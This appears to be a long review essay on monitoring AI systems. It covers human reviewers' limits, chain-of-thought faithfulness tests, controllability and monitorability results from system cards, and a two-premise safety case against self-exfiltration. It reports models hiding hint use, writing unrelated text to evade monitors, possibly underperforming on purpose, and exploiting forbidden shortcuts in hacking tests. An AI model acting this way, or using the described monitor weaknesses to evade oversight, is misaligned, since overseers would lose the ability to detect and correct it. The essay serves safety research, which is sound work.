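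People can predict a simpler model's output quite well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers in total estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone in a given experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Some participants also saw the model's formula, which used either two features or eight. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula (in the first experiment, $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom, plus a constant) guessed best by a clear margin. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed less accurately than those who saw no formula.

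### Noticing when an output is wrong

Being able to predict the apartment model's output did not help people catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a few apartments with odd layouts, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than those who saw only the output.

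The researchers suspected that the figures on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, a warning that the layout was unusual led people to correct the model's price more, again with no significant difference between those who could see the formula and those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first and training a separate model to flag unusual cases. In safety monitoring, a reviewer would see the session before the verdict, and perhaps an opaque out-of-distribution detector would flag unusual sessions to help her read an understandable monitor.

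The experiments also show a benefit of readable models. The researchers came up with the odd apartments by reading the formula and noticing that it overpriced extra bathrooms. They write that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. An assessor with a week to study a monitor's rule could find them the same way, even if an operator with half a minute could not.

Expert knowledge of the subject does not solve the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time. They then saw an AI model's ratings for further patients, and half of them also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the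 model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

For some patients, however, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One rated pneumonia as likely for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Pneumonia is a lung disease, so a heat map centred on the bones should have been a warning. Biased models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The confidence interval for the benefit of heat maps runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped a little, but they clearly did not restore the lost accuracy. Jabbour attributed this to clinicians having to understand both the heat map and what it implies about the model. Each clinician saw only nine cases, which gave them little chance to learn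 how a model usually behaved.

An assessor has an advantage over these clinicians because her job is to look for flaws. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this helps. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on an irrelevant cue planted in the training images. The researchers told only one of two groups of participants about possible false cues.

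Some participants saw no explanation, some saw a heat map, and some saw the training images that had most influenced the classifier. Others saw concept scores, which showed how strongly the output depended on features people had named in advance, such as stripes. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
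|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible cues and had concept scores to check for them rejected the flawed model. The explanations made uninformed people more cautious, but they still gave the flawed model a median rating of 3 instead of 4, which is not a clear rejection. Uninformed people who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a median rating of 3. In a separate analysis without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted the planted cue even in models that did not rely on it, so a careful reviewer could also reject a sound model.

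Rudin claimed that even an explained model would have made it impossible to miss that an X-ray network was responding to the word "portable". This experiment suggests that people miss such flaws quite easily unless they already suspect them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to score different kinds of explanation on this task. An explanation that scored well would be worth showing to people, but they would still have to notice what it revealed.

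Performance figures may help people as much as explanations do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, 121 participants received diagnostic advice from an AI model. One group also saw figures for the model's performance, another saw how much each symptom or other feature had contributed, and a third saw examples. All three groups detected between 60 and 62 per cent of infections on average, compared with 10 per cent when participants used a standard clinical rule. The similar results across the three groups are a point in favour of opaque monitors with measured performance.

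### Saying what would change the verdict

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify which earlier step in a model's written reasoning a later step depends on. The 80 participants all had a university degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered the same 50 questions about reasoning texts that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving school maths problems. In each question, one sentence was marked as the target, and participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write something different in place of the target.

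The researchers found the correct answers by experiment. If q is the maths problem and s₁ to s_{t−1} are the sentences before the target, the target depends on an earlier sentence s_c when

M(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, s_{t−1} without s_c)

Here M is the next sentence the model writes, with all randomness switched off, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another language model judged whether the meanings differed, and the researchers confirmed its judgements on a sample of 200 sentences.

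Participants chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 per cent. Neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of participants agreed on an answer. That answer was correct for only 42 per cent of these questions according to the abstract, or 40 per cent according to the results section.

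The average combines very different scores for different models. Participants scored 37.8 per cent on texts by DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9 per cent on texts by Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing. On the Qwen-3 questions, a plausible reading of the text tended to lead people to a wrong answer.

In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence notes that each sprint is 60 metres. The natural choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the figures from the problem, but the correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the repeated figures may have changed nothing because the model could still read them in the problem. A sentence can therefore be useful to the model and still count as having no influence if the same information appears elsewhere. This definition of influence may explain part of the gap between the readers and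 the models. The questions also drew on only 15 maths problems, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about other reasoning texts.

Levy and colleagues did not test whether people can spot a harmful plan that a model states openly. A reviewer who reads "Let's hack" doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led to it. The study's result matters more for an investigator who wants to know why the model formed the plan, or for a developer who removes the passage that seems responsible and expects the behaviour to stop. Whether the text is faithful to the model's computation is a separate question.

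### Reading what an agent did

A reviewer who checks an agent usually has to find a problem in a long record, and research from 2025 and 2026 comes closer to that task. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in a model's reasoning about 400 moral scenarios. Readers often overlooked the flaws when they agreed with the model's verdict. This could be a serious problem for people who review alarms, because a reviewer who expects most alarms to be false is already inclined to agree with any account that makes a session look harmless.

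In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people supervise an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it works. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the agent listed its steps. In another task, the agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed this, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

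The researchers then tried different ways of presenting the record. People found the most errors with a summary organised around the task's requirements, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task in a reasonable way. The final design set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old design. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they are consistent with the design making people feel informed without helping them understand.

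*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same combination of confidence and missed errors among programmers. In the study, 36 people worked on Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was either correct, contained a defect that passed the automatic checks, or contained a defect that made the checks fail. The study recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart responses. Participants readily identified the defects that made the checks fail, but they often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident. This was sometimes because they ran only generic checks and sometimes because they misread visible evidence of the defect.

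This finding supports both kinds of monitor. An alarm makes a silent failure visible, and people in the study examined visible failures properly, even though a failed check explains much less than a chain of thought. However, every failed check in this experiment indicated a real problem.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its outputs and need to supervise it while it runs. But eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to check the result.

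### A hundred false alarms for each real one

Errors were common in most of the experiments. Half of Siu's specifications were invalid, and half of the AI ratings that Jabbour's clinicians saw came from biased models. Someone reviewing a safety monitor's alarms, however, may rarely find a real hazard.

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is hazardous, and that a monitor flags 95 per cent of hazardous sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. These figures are invented. In a million sessions, the monitor flags 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Reviewers read about 106 alarms for each true one. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, they need 841 hours, or 21 working weeks of 40 hours.

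Reviewers will also misjudge some true alarms. If h is the share of true alarms that they recognise and d is the monitor's detection rate, then the share of hazards that someone stops is at most

d × h

With h at 80 per cent, reviewers stop 76 of the 100 hazards. The monitor misses five, and the reviewers dismiss the other 19. A safety case that cited only the 95 per cent detection rate would leave out most of the failures. Reviewers can also err by upholding false alarms. If they uphold 2 per cent of them, they will interrupt about 200 harmless sessions to stop 76 hazardous ones.

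The size of h probably depends on how many alarms people have to read. The table shows what could happen if it does, again with invented figures.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | Alarms per true alarm | True alarms recognised | Hazards stopped, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 106 | 80% | 76 |
| 99% | 1% | 102 | 80% | 79 |
| 99% | 3% | 304 | 60% | 59 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 12 | 90% | 81 |

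The monitor in the bottom row has the lowest detection rate but stops the most hazards, because it sends reviewers far fewer false alarms. An assessor needs to know how well reviewers perform under each workload to tell which of these monitors is safest, whether or not the monitors give reasons.

Recognition is likely to fall as false alarms increase, although none of the experiments described here measured this. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research in which reliable automation made people complacent, and other work in which repeatedly checking results contributed to fatigue. They also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said of a system that kept succeeding, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Reviewers of alarms instead learn that the monitor is usually wrong,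 and may come to dismiss its alarms as automatically as the first user came to accept the AI's work. However, interviews can only show how people remember their behaviour, and several interviewees said they noticed their lapses only afterwards.

Fatigue is also the strongest practical argument for readable reports. Anthropic expected a story about Voldemort to set off a monitor for harmful plans. A reviewer who sees only a high score must read the session to learn that it is fiction, while a report that quotes the relevant lines might let her clear it in 30 seconds. At that speed, the 10,094 alarms in the example would take 84 hours instead of 841. The faster review helps only if she does not clear true alarms just as quickly.

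### When a language model writes the summary

Few people want to read a model's full chain of thought. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), who had to find errors in chains of thought, described them as too long, repetitive, and hard to follow when the model corrected itself or changed direction. They asked for summaries that highlighted assumptions and turning points, and for a tool that would check each step. A language model can write the summaries and check the steps, but the reviewer then has to judge that model's account of what the first model did.

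Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that a record detailed enough to reveal errors is overwhelming, while a summary of the overall process can hide mistakes in carrying it out. Suppose that the summaries in the alarm example omit the decisive passage for a tenth of the true alarms, and reviewers read nothing else. They would then stop only 68 of the 100 hazards (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8). If the shorter text also helped them recognise 90 per cent of the remaining true alarms, they would stop 77, almost exactly as many as without summaries. The summaries would then have saved reviewers a great deal of time without strengthening the safety case.

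A language model can also give a convincing reason for an alarm that has no basis. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) asked language models to monitor reasoning texts for errors. In one experiment with seven monitors, they left the reasoning unchanged but supplied a false answer, presented as trusted, that contradicted the reasoning's conclusion. The share of error-free texts that the monitors flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 82.9 per cent of the new alarms, the monitor blamed a specific step in the middle of the reasoning, although that step contained no error.

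When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight monitors correct reference answers, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed texts flagged and the share of sound texts cleared) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from texts that reached a wrong answer, and the monitors became no better at finding bad reasoning in texts that reached the right one. They seem to have compared each text's answer with the reference and then, when the two differed, picked a step to label as the error.

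A reviewer who trusted such reports would think she knew why each alarm had gone off. Still, she can check a specific claim, unlike a bare score. If the report names the fourth step, she can read it and see that nothing is wrong. A well-designed tool would therefore show the original passage next to the claim, and might withhold the monitor's verdict until she had formed her own view, as in the third apartment experiment. Omissions would be harder for her to catch, because a summary can't direct her to a passage it leaves out. Someone would have to read a random sample of the full records to find out how often summaries omit something.

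### Training reviewers and measuring what they catch

Better training might help, but general education and experience seem not to be enough. Levy's participants did equally badly whatever their background, and Siu's experts were overconfident. Siu and colleagues cite Rick Vinter's research on another formal language, which found that short courses taught people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly, and that years of experience best predicted accuracy. Because formal methods experts mostly practise constructing rules, Siu and colleagues propose borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, who practise finding ways to break them. They also suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. Neither idea has been tested in an experiment yet.

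Telling people what to look for had the clearest effect, but only with one of the three kinds of explanation that Adebayo and colleagues tried. Such guidance also suits known dangers much better than unknown ones. Reviewers who have practised on a list of deceptive behaviours may become quicker to dismiss anything not on the list.

A developer can at least test its own reviewers by planting hazardous sessions among the ordinary alarms without telling them which ones. Suppose reviewers recognise 40 of 50 planted cases. The best estimate of h is then 80 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 67 to 89 per cent. In the alarm example, that means reviewers would stop between 64 and 84 of the 100 hazards. The test also slightly overstates the reviewers' performance, because adding 50 cases to the 95 true alarms raises the share of alarms that are hazardous from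 one in 106 to one in 70. Spreading the planted cases over several months would reduce this effect and show whether recognition falls as reviewers get used to false alarms.

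## Does a readable output show what the model computes?

A reviewer can correctly understand an explanation of a model's output and still reach a false conclusion, because the explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what determined that output. Reading more carefully won't show whether an explanation is faithful, because an unfaithful one can be just as clear and plausible. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something that could influence the model and checking whether the explanation changes with it.

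*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was higher in medical AI (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), where a misleading explanation could lead to injury.

### Changing a cause to test the explanation

A heat map can look convincing without showing what an image classifier relies on. Julius Adebayo and colleagues gave early evidence of this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. A heat map that showed what the network relied on should have changed beyond recognition. Some methods' maps did, but others stayed much the same and mostly traced the outlines of objects. People tend to find such maps convincing because they look at outlines too. A driving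 monitor that compares heat maps of traffic signs would be of little use if its maps failed this test.

For language models, researchers usually plant a hint. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. The measured faithfulness is

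F = (runs in which the hint changed the answer and the text mentions it) / (runs in which the hint changed the answer)

Runs in which the model ignored the hint don't count, because there was no influence to report. Miles Turpin and colleagues did a similar experiment in 2023. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but never appeared in their reasoning.

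Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that they also often used a hint without mentioning it. How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the hint. In an earlier Anthropic test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 60 per cent of the time when the hint was an expert's opinion, but never when it was grading code that gave away the answer.

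Which text the monitor reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced 12 openly available reasoning models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4 per cent of cases, only in its answer in 0.5 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. The chain of thought therefore mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases, and the answer in about 33 per cent. The 88 per cent figure is much higher than Anthropic's, but the models and hints were different, so the comparison doesn't show that models have become more faithful.

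The hint test can make a model look less faithful than it is. A model may change its answer by chance, in which case leaving the hint out of its reasoning is not unfaithful. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on multiple-choice questions without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Anthropic's later work corrected for random guessing among all the options, but METR points out that a model that has ruled out two of four options will guess right more often than this correction assumes.

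*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, more fundamentally, that leaving out a hint isn't the same as being unfaithful. The test treats a missing step as a fault, which assumes that a model's internal computation can be written out as a series of steps. If much of the computation doesn't fit naturally into such a series, any readable account will leave something out. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but a reviewer who needs to know about the hint still can't learn of it from the chain of thought.

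Another kind of test measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning text. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that, among one company's models, a model with 13 billion parameters relied on its text more than smaller or larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examined the measure, and its title suggests why low reliance is hard to interpret. A model that can already answer accurately without reasoning will give the same answer whatever the text contains. Whether the model needed the text therefore matters a great deal for a safety case.

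### Text that the model needs

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) replied to Anthropic's results by arguing, as Korbak and colleagues also did, that if a model needs to write as a form of working memory to do a task, some trace of the work should appear in the text.

To test this, METR gave three models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B, difficult maths questions with whole-number answers. It kept only questions that a model had failed in all ten attempts without help, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues. Some stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. It classed a clue as requiring a chain of thought if the model solved it at most 1 per cent of the time when it had to answer immediately. The three clues METR copied from Anthropic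 were all easy enough for the models to use without reasoning.

METR distinguished two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge that it used a clue, while the relaxed one requires only that the text show every major step of the reasoning. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model fails the strict standard because it gives a false account of where the sum came from, but it passes the relaxed one because a reader can follow the whole calculation.

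The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on difficult clues. By the relaxed standard, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful runs among the 21,272 in which the clue required a chain of thought, and it suspected those might have been mislabelled.

METR also built a detector, a language model that read the question, the reasoning and the answer but was not given the clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs in which the model being tested had used a clue, with a false alarm rate of 3.8 per cent. It still detected about 99 per cent when the clues were so easy that the model never needed to reason about them. A text can therefore leave out the cause of an answer and still contain signs that something was odd, such as the model reaching the answer to a very hard problem without solving it.

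METR acknowledges that these rates would not be good enough for every use. If one session in 10,000 were hazardous, a false alarm rate of 3.8 per cent would produce about 380 false alarms for each real one. The experiment may also have made detection too easy. The runs with and without clues used different prompts, and METR had to give the models an unnatural instruction to make them use the clues, which sometimes left odd traces in their reasoning. Specialists spent 119 hours looking for prompts that would make the models' reasoning less revealing, but METR did not try to achieve this through training. It says its results show only that the models didn't obscure their reasoning by default in these settings, not that they were unable to.

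Using a clue to solve a maths problem is also a poor proxy for sabotage. METR expects complex harmful behaviour to show up in the text because such behaviour requires planning. It is much less confident that simple harmful behaviour will show up. For example, a model could let an applicant's ethnicity influence its assessment of a CV without writing anything about it.

### A safety case in two parts

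In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) bases a safety case on a distinction drawn by Scott Emmons and colleagues between text that a model needs to reach a result and text that rationalises a result it could have reached anyway. He accepts that developers can't take the chain of thought as a true record of how a model reached its answer.

His example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's servers. In outline, the argument is:

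1. The model cannot copy itself out without writing down the reasoning that the task requires.
2. If it does write that reasoning, a monitor detects it.
3. The developer's system stops the model when the monitor raises an alarm.
4. Therefore, the model cannot copy itself out.

To gather evidence for the first premise, developers would run their existing tests of dangerous capabilities while preventing the model from reasoning in writing, and look for the best performance it can achieve. If the model still fails, they have what Schulz calls an inability safety case for the model without its chain of thought. The second premise requires tests in which the model does write the necessary reasoning and developers measure how often the monitor detects it.

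The argument doesn't require the whole text to be faithful. A model might leave out why it chose one programming language over another, give a reason that had no influence on the choice, or do some harmless calculation without writing it down. None of this helps it copy itself to an outside server. It might even write that it was checking a backup while it located its own weights and looked for a server to receive them. A monitor that watched for those steps could still raise an alarm, just as a reader can follow the sum in METR's example without believing in the dream.

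A small calculation shows how the two premises fit together. Let u be the share of attempts that could succeed without written reasoning, and d the monitor's detection rate on the rest. The share of attempts that could succeed undetected is at most

u + (1 − u)(1 − d)

In an invented example where d is 99 per cent and u is zero, at most 1 per cent of attempts get through. If u is 20 per cent, the limit rises to 20.8 per cent. Raising the monitor's detection rate to 99.9 per cent lowers it only to 20.1 per cent, because a better monitor doesn't help where the first premise is false.

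Schulz limits such a case to one dangerous task, and a developer would have to repeat it for the others. Any route to catastrophe that produces no readable reasoning needs a separate argument. People could read the reasoning during testing before release, but wide use would generate far too much of it, so an AI monitor would have to do most of the reading.

### Where each premise could fail

Testing what a model can do without written reasoning is difficult. If testers block only the chain of thought, the model may work through the problem in its answer instead. The test would then overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning, which could lead developers to reject a sound safety case but wouldn't make anyone less safe. Underestimating the model, however, is dangerous. Schulz cites research in which models performed better when they could produce meaningless filler text, apparently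 because the extra length gave them more room to compute. A test that forced an immediate answer would miss this ability. Models may also deliberately do badly in a test.

The first premise can also be true of one model and false of the next. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to follow GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested how difficult a competition maths problem each model could solve half the time without a chain of thought, measuring difficulty by the time a person would need. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results as 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Solving competition maths problems is also very different from escaping a server. But a developer that had argued that Sol could not escape a server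 without a chain of thought could not have assumed the same about Astra.

The second premise fails if the model writes its reasoning in a form that the monitor can't follow, or if the monitor misses it. For models in wide use, Schulz wants testers to give the model every kind of help with avoiding detection that a prompt could contain, because it might come across similar text once people are using it. If any of that help works, the premise is false. He allows a lower standard when the safety case relies on monitoring only during tests before release, since developers then control what the model reads. Under either standard, the test could give the wrong result if the model hides its ability to evade the monitor.

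One of OpenAI's tests of Astra comes close to testing the second premise. The researchers chose maths problems that Astra needs to reason about in writing, and told it to solve them covertly while it worked on a programming task. A monitor that saw its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time. But when OpenAI told Astra to evade detection on tasks that needed little or no written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. If both results hold more generally, most of the remaining risk comes from the first premise.

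### How much control a model has over its reasoning text

Developers also measure how easily a model can alter its reasoning text on instruction, which they call chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduced the standard test. The test pairs a problem with a harmless instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lower-case letters or to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome". The score is the share of reasoning texts in which the model complies. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't avoid a word when asked would probably also struggle to keep signs of misconduct out of its reasoning.

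Early results were encouraging. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, more than 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning between 0.1 and 36.1 per cent of the time, and most scored below 10 per cent. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of the time. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. OpenAI welcomed the results in its post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

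OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) was the first to include the measure. The table combines its figures with those in the Astra card, published six months later.

| Model | Length of reasoning text | Share that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 1.7% |
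| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 750 to 1,250 tokens | 60.9% |

The first two rows are not comparable with the other three. Models have less control over longer texts, and 10,000 characters of ordinary English is roughly 2,500 tokens, at least twice the length of the texts in the lower rows. The table therefore does not show that controllability rose from 0.3 to 60.9 per cent. The rise from 1.7 to 60.9 per cent is a fair comparison, because OpenAI measured all three models on texts of similar length. UK AISI found a similar change in its own test, where Sol followed the instruction in 48 per cent of samples and Astra in 93 per cent. It also found that Astra's control weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning.

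In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" without thinking about the question. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. A model can recall a name without reasoning, so the example doesn't show that Astra could plan something complicated while writing about something unrelated. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text.

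OpenAI does not yet know why controllability rose. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning during training, and quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the rise. Controllability rose along with Astra's ability to do tasks without a chain of thought. The earlier study that The Decoder reported had found that reinforcement learning made models much less able to control their reasoning, but Astra's control increased during that stage of training. A safety case that used the earlier finding to predict low controllability would have been wrong about Astra.

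### What Astra's reasoning gives away

A low controllability score doesn't guarantee that a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the text. That is monitorability, which OpenAI measures separately. In its tests, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a planted hint influenced it, and the researchers compare the answer with the facts. The score combines the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f:

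g² = d(1 − f)

A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cases with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent scores 0.81. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores zero because its false alarm rate, f, is 1.

With a monitor that read only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of text, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly so, and it often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. That comparison helps explain the gap, but it makes Astra look better than it should in a safety case, because a monitor has to work with the text the model actually writes. At the same medium setting for reasoning effort, Astra's texts were much shorter than Sol's, and its scores were lower in almost every test.

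In a few tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote at length. One of these tests used health questions, with a patient's opinion as the planted influence. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of it. Earlier models failed in the same way in the hint tests. Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better on this test with Astra than with Sol. Developers therefore can't assume that the chain of thought always reveals more than the final answer.

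The text is also becoming harder to read. UK AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models and more often encountered unclear phrases. During its tests, outside users of the model received summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing, so outside assessors could not monitor the reasoning they covered.

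OpenAI wrote that if later models declined as much again, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour with its current monitors. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra mentioned earlier also support this concern.

### When a new model arrives

The results for Sol and Astra mean that a safety case based on readable reasoning applies to only one model, and arguably to only one version of it. For each new model, the developer has to treat both of Schulz's premises as unproven. It makes sense to test the first premise first, because if the new model can do the dangerous task without writing out its reasoning, improving the monitor won't make the safety case valid, and the developer will need different evidence for that task.

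If the first premise holds, the developer should measure the monitor's performance again at the lengths and reasoning settings that people will use. An average over many kinds of task could hide poor performance on the kind that matters. For example, a safety case about self-exfiltration needs results on reasoning about self-exfiltration, and good results on health questions would be weak evidence for it.

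Someone also has to read a sample of the cases behind each score. GPT-5.4 Thinking appeared harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking in two groups of tests, but when OpenAI checked the cases by hand, much of the decline seemed to come from faulty grading. In one group, the monitor correctly detected that the model had used a hint, but the grader counted this as a false alarm because the final answer did not seem biased. OpenAI decided to drop both groups until it had improved them. Some of Astra's better scores were also artefacts of the grading, so developers should check high scores as carefully as low ones.

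The developer should set its limits before it sees the results. For example, it might commit in the safety case to withholding some of the model's permissions if the detection rate on a dangerous task falls below 95 per cent. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is well aligned. It gave no figure when it announced this, so an assessor cannot tell how close Astra came to the limit.

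When readable reasoning no longer supports a claim, the claim needs other support, such as the probes and access limits described earlier. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor was also much less likely to miss misconduct when it saw the model's actions as well as its reasoning. However, OpenAI based its decision to release Astra mainly on evidence that the model was better aligned than Sol.

Some of that evidence also depends on the chain of thought. In a simulation of 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. OpenAI says it identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, and Astra's is less informative, so part of the improvement could be misconduct that the monitor missed. Other tests avoid this problem by grading what the model did. In one, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and left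 a forbidden shortcut available. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4 per cent of attempts, and Astra never attacked it. As chains of thought become less informative, assessors will need more evidence of this kind, though it covers only the situations that testers thought to build.

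## Do understandable monitors detect fewer failures?

Developers would have little reason to choose an opaque monitor if a readable one caught as many failures, even if reviewers sometimes misread the readable monitor's explanations. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is hard to apply to most of the monitors in dispute, which are used on images or language models. Researchers would have to test both kinds of monitor on the same failures to settle the question, and they have seldom done so.

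### Fuzzy rules for a car's object detector

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, compared a readable monitor with several alternatives and built a safety case around the readable one. This monitor predicts when a car's object detector will miss something. Its eight inputs describe the driving conditions: the weather, the type of road, the time of day, whether the image is blurry or low in contrast, and numerical scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. It does not process the camera image as a whole.

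The monitor sorts images into groups with similar conditions. Each group has a prototype, a typical set of conditions that an engineer can look at as an example photograph. If o is the list of conditions for a new image and p_k is the prototype of group k, the image's degree of membership in the group is

μ_k(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p_k‖² / σ_k²)

Here ‖o − p_k‖ is the distance between the two lists and σ_k measures how widely the group is spread. An image that matches the prototype exactly has a membership of 1. At a distance of one σ_k membership falls to 0.5, and at three it falls to 0.1. Because membership is a matter of degree, engineers call the method fuzzy. Each group has one rule:

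IF o resembles p_k, THEN φ = a₀ + a₁o₁ + … + a₈o₈

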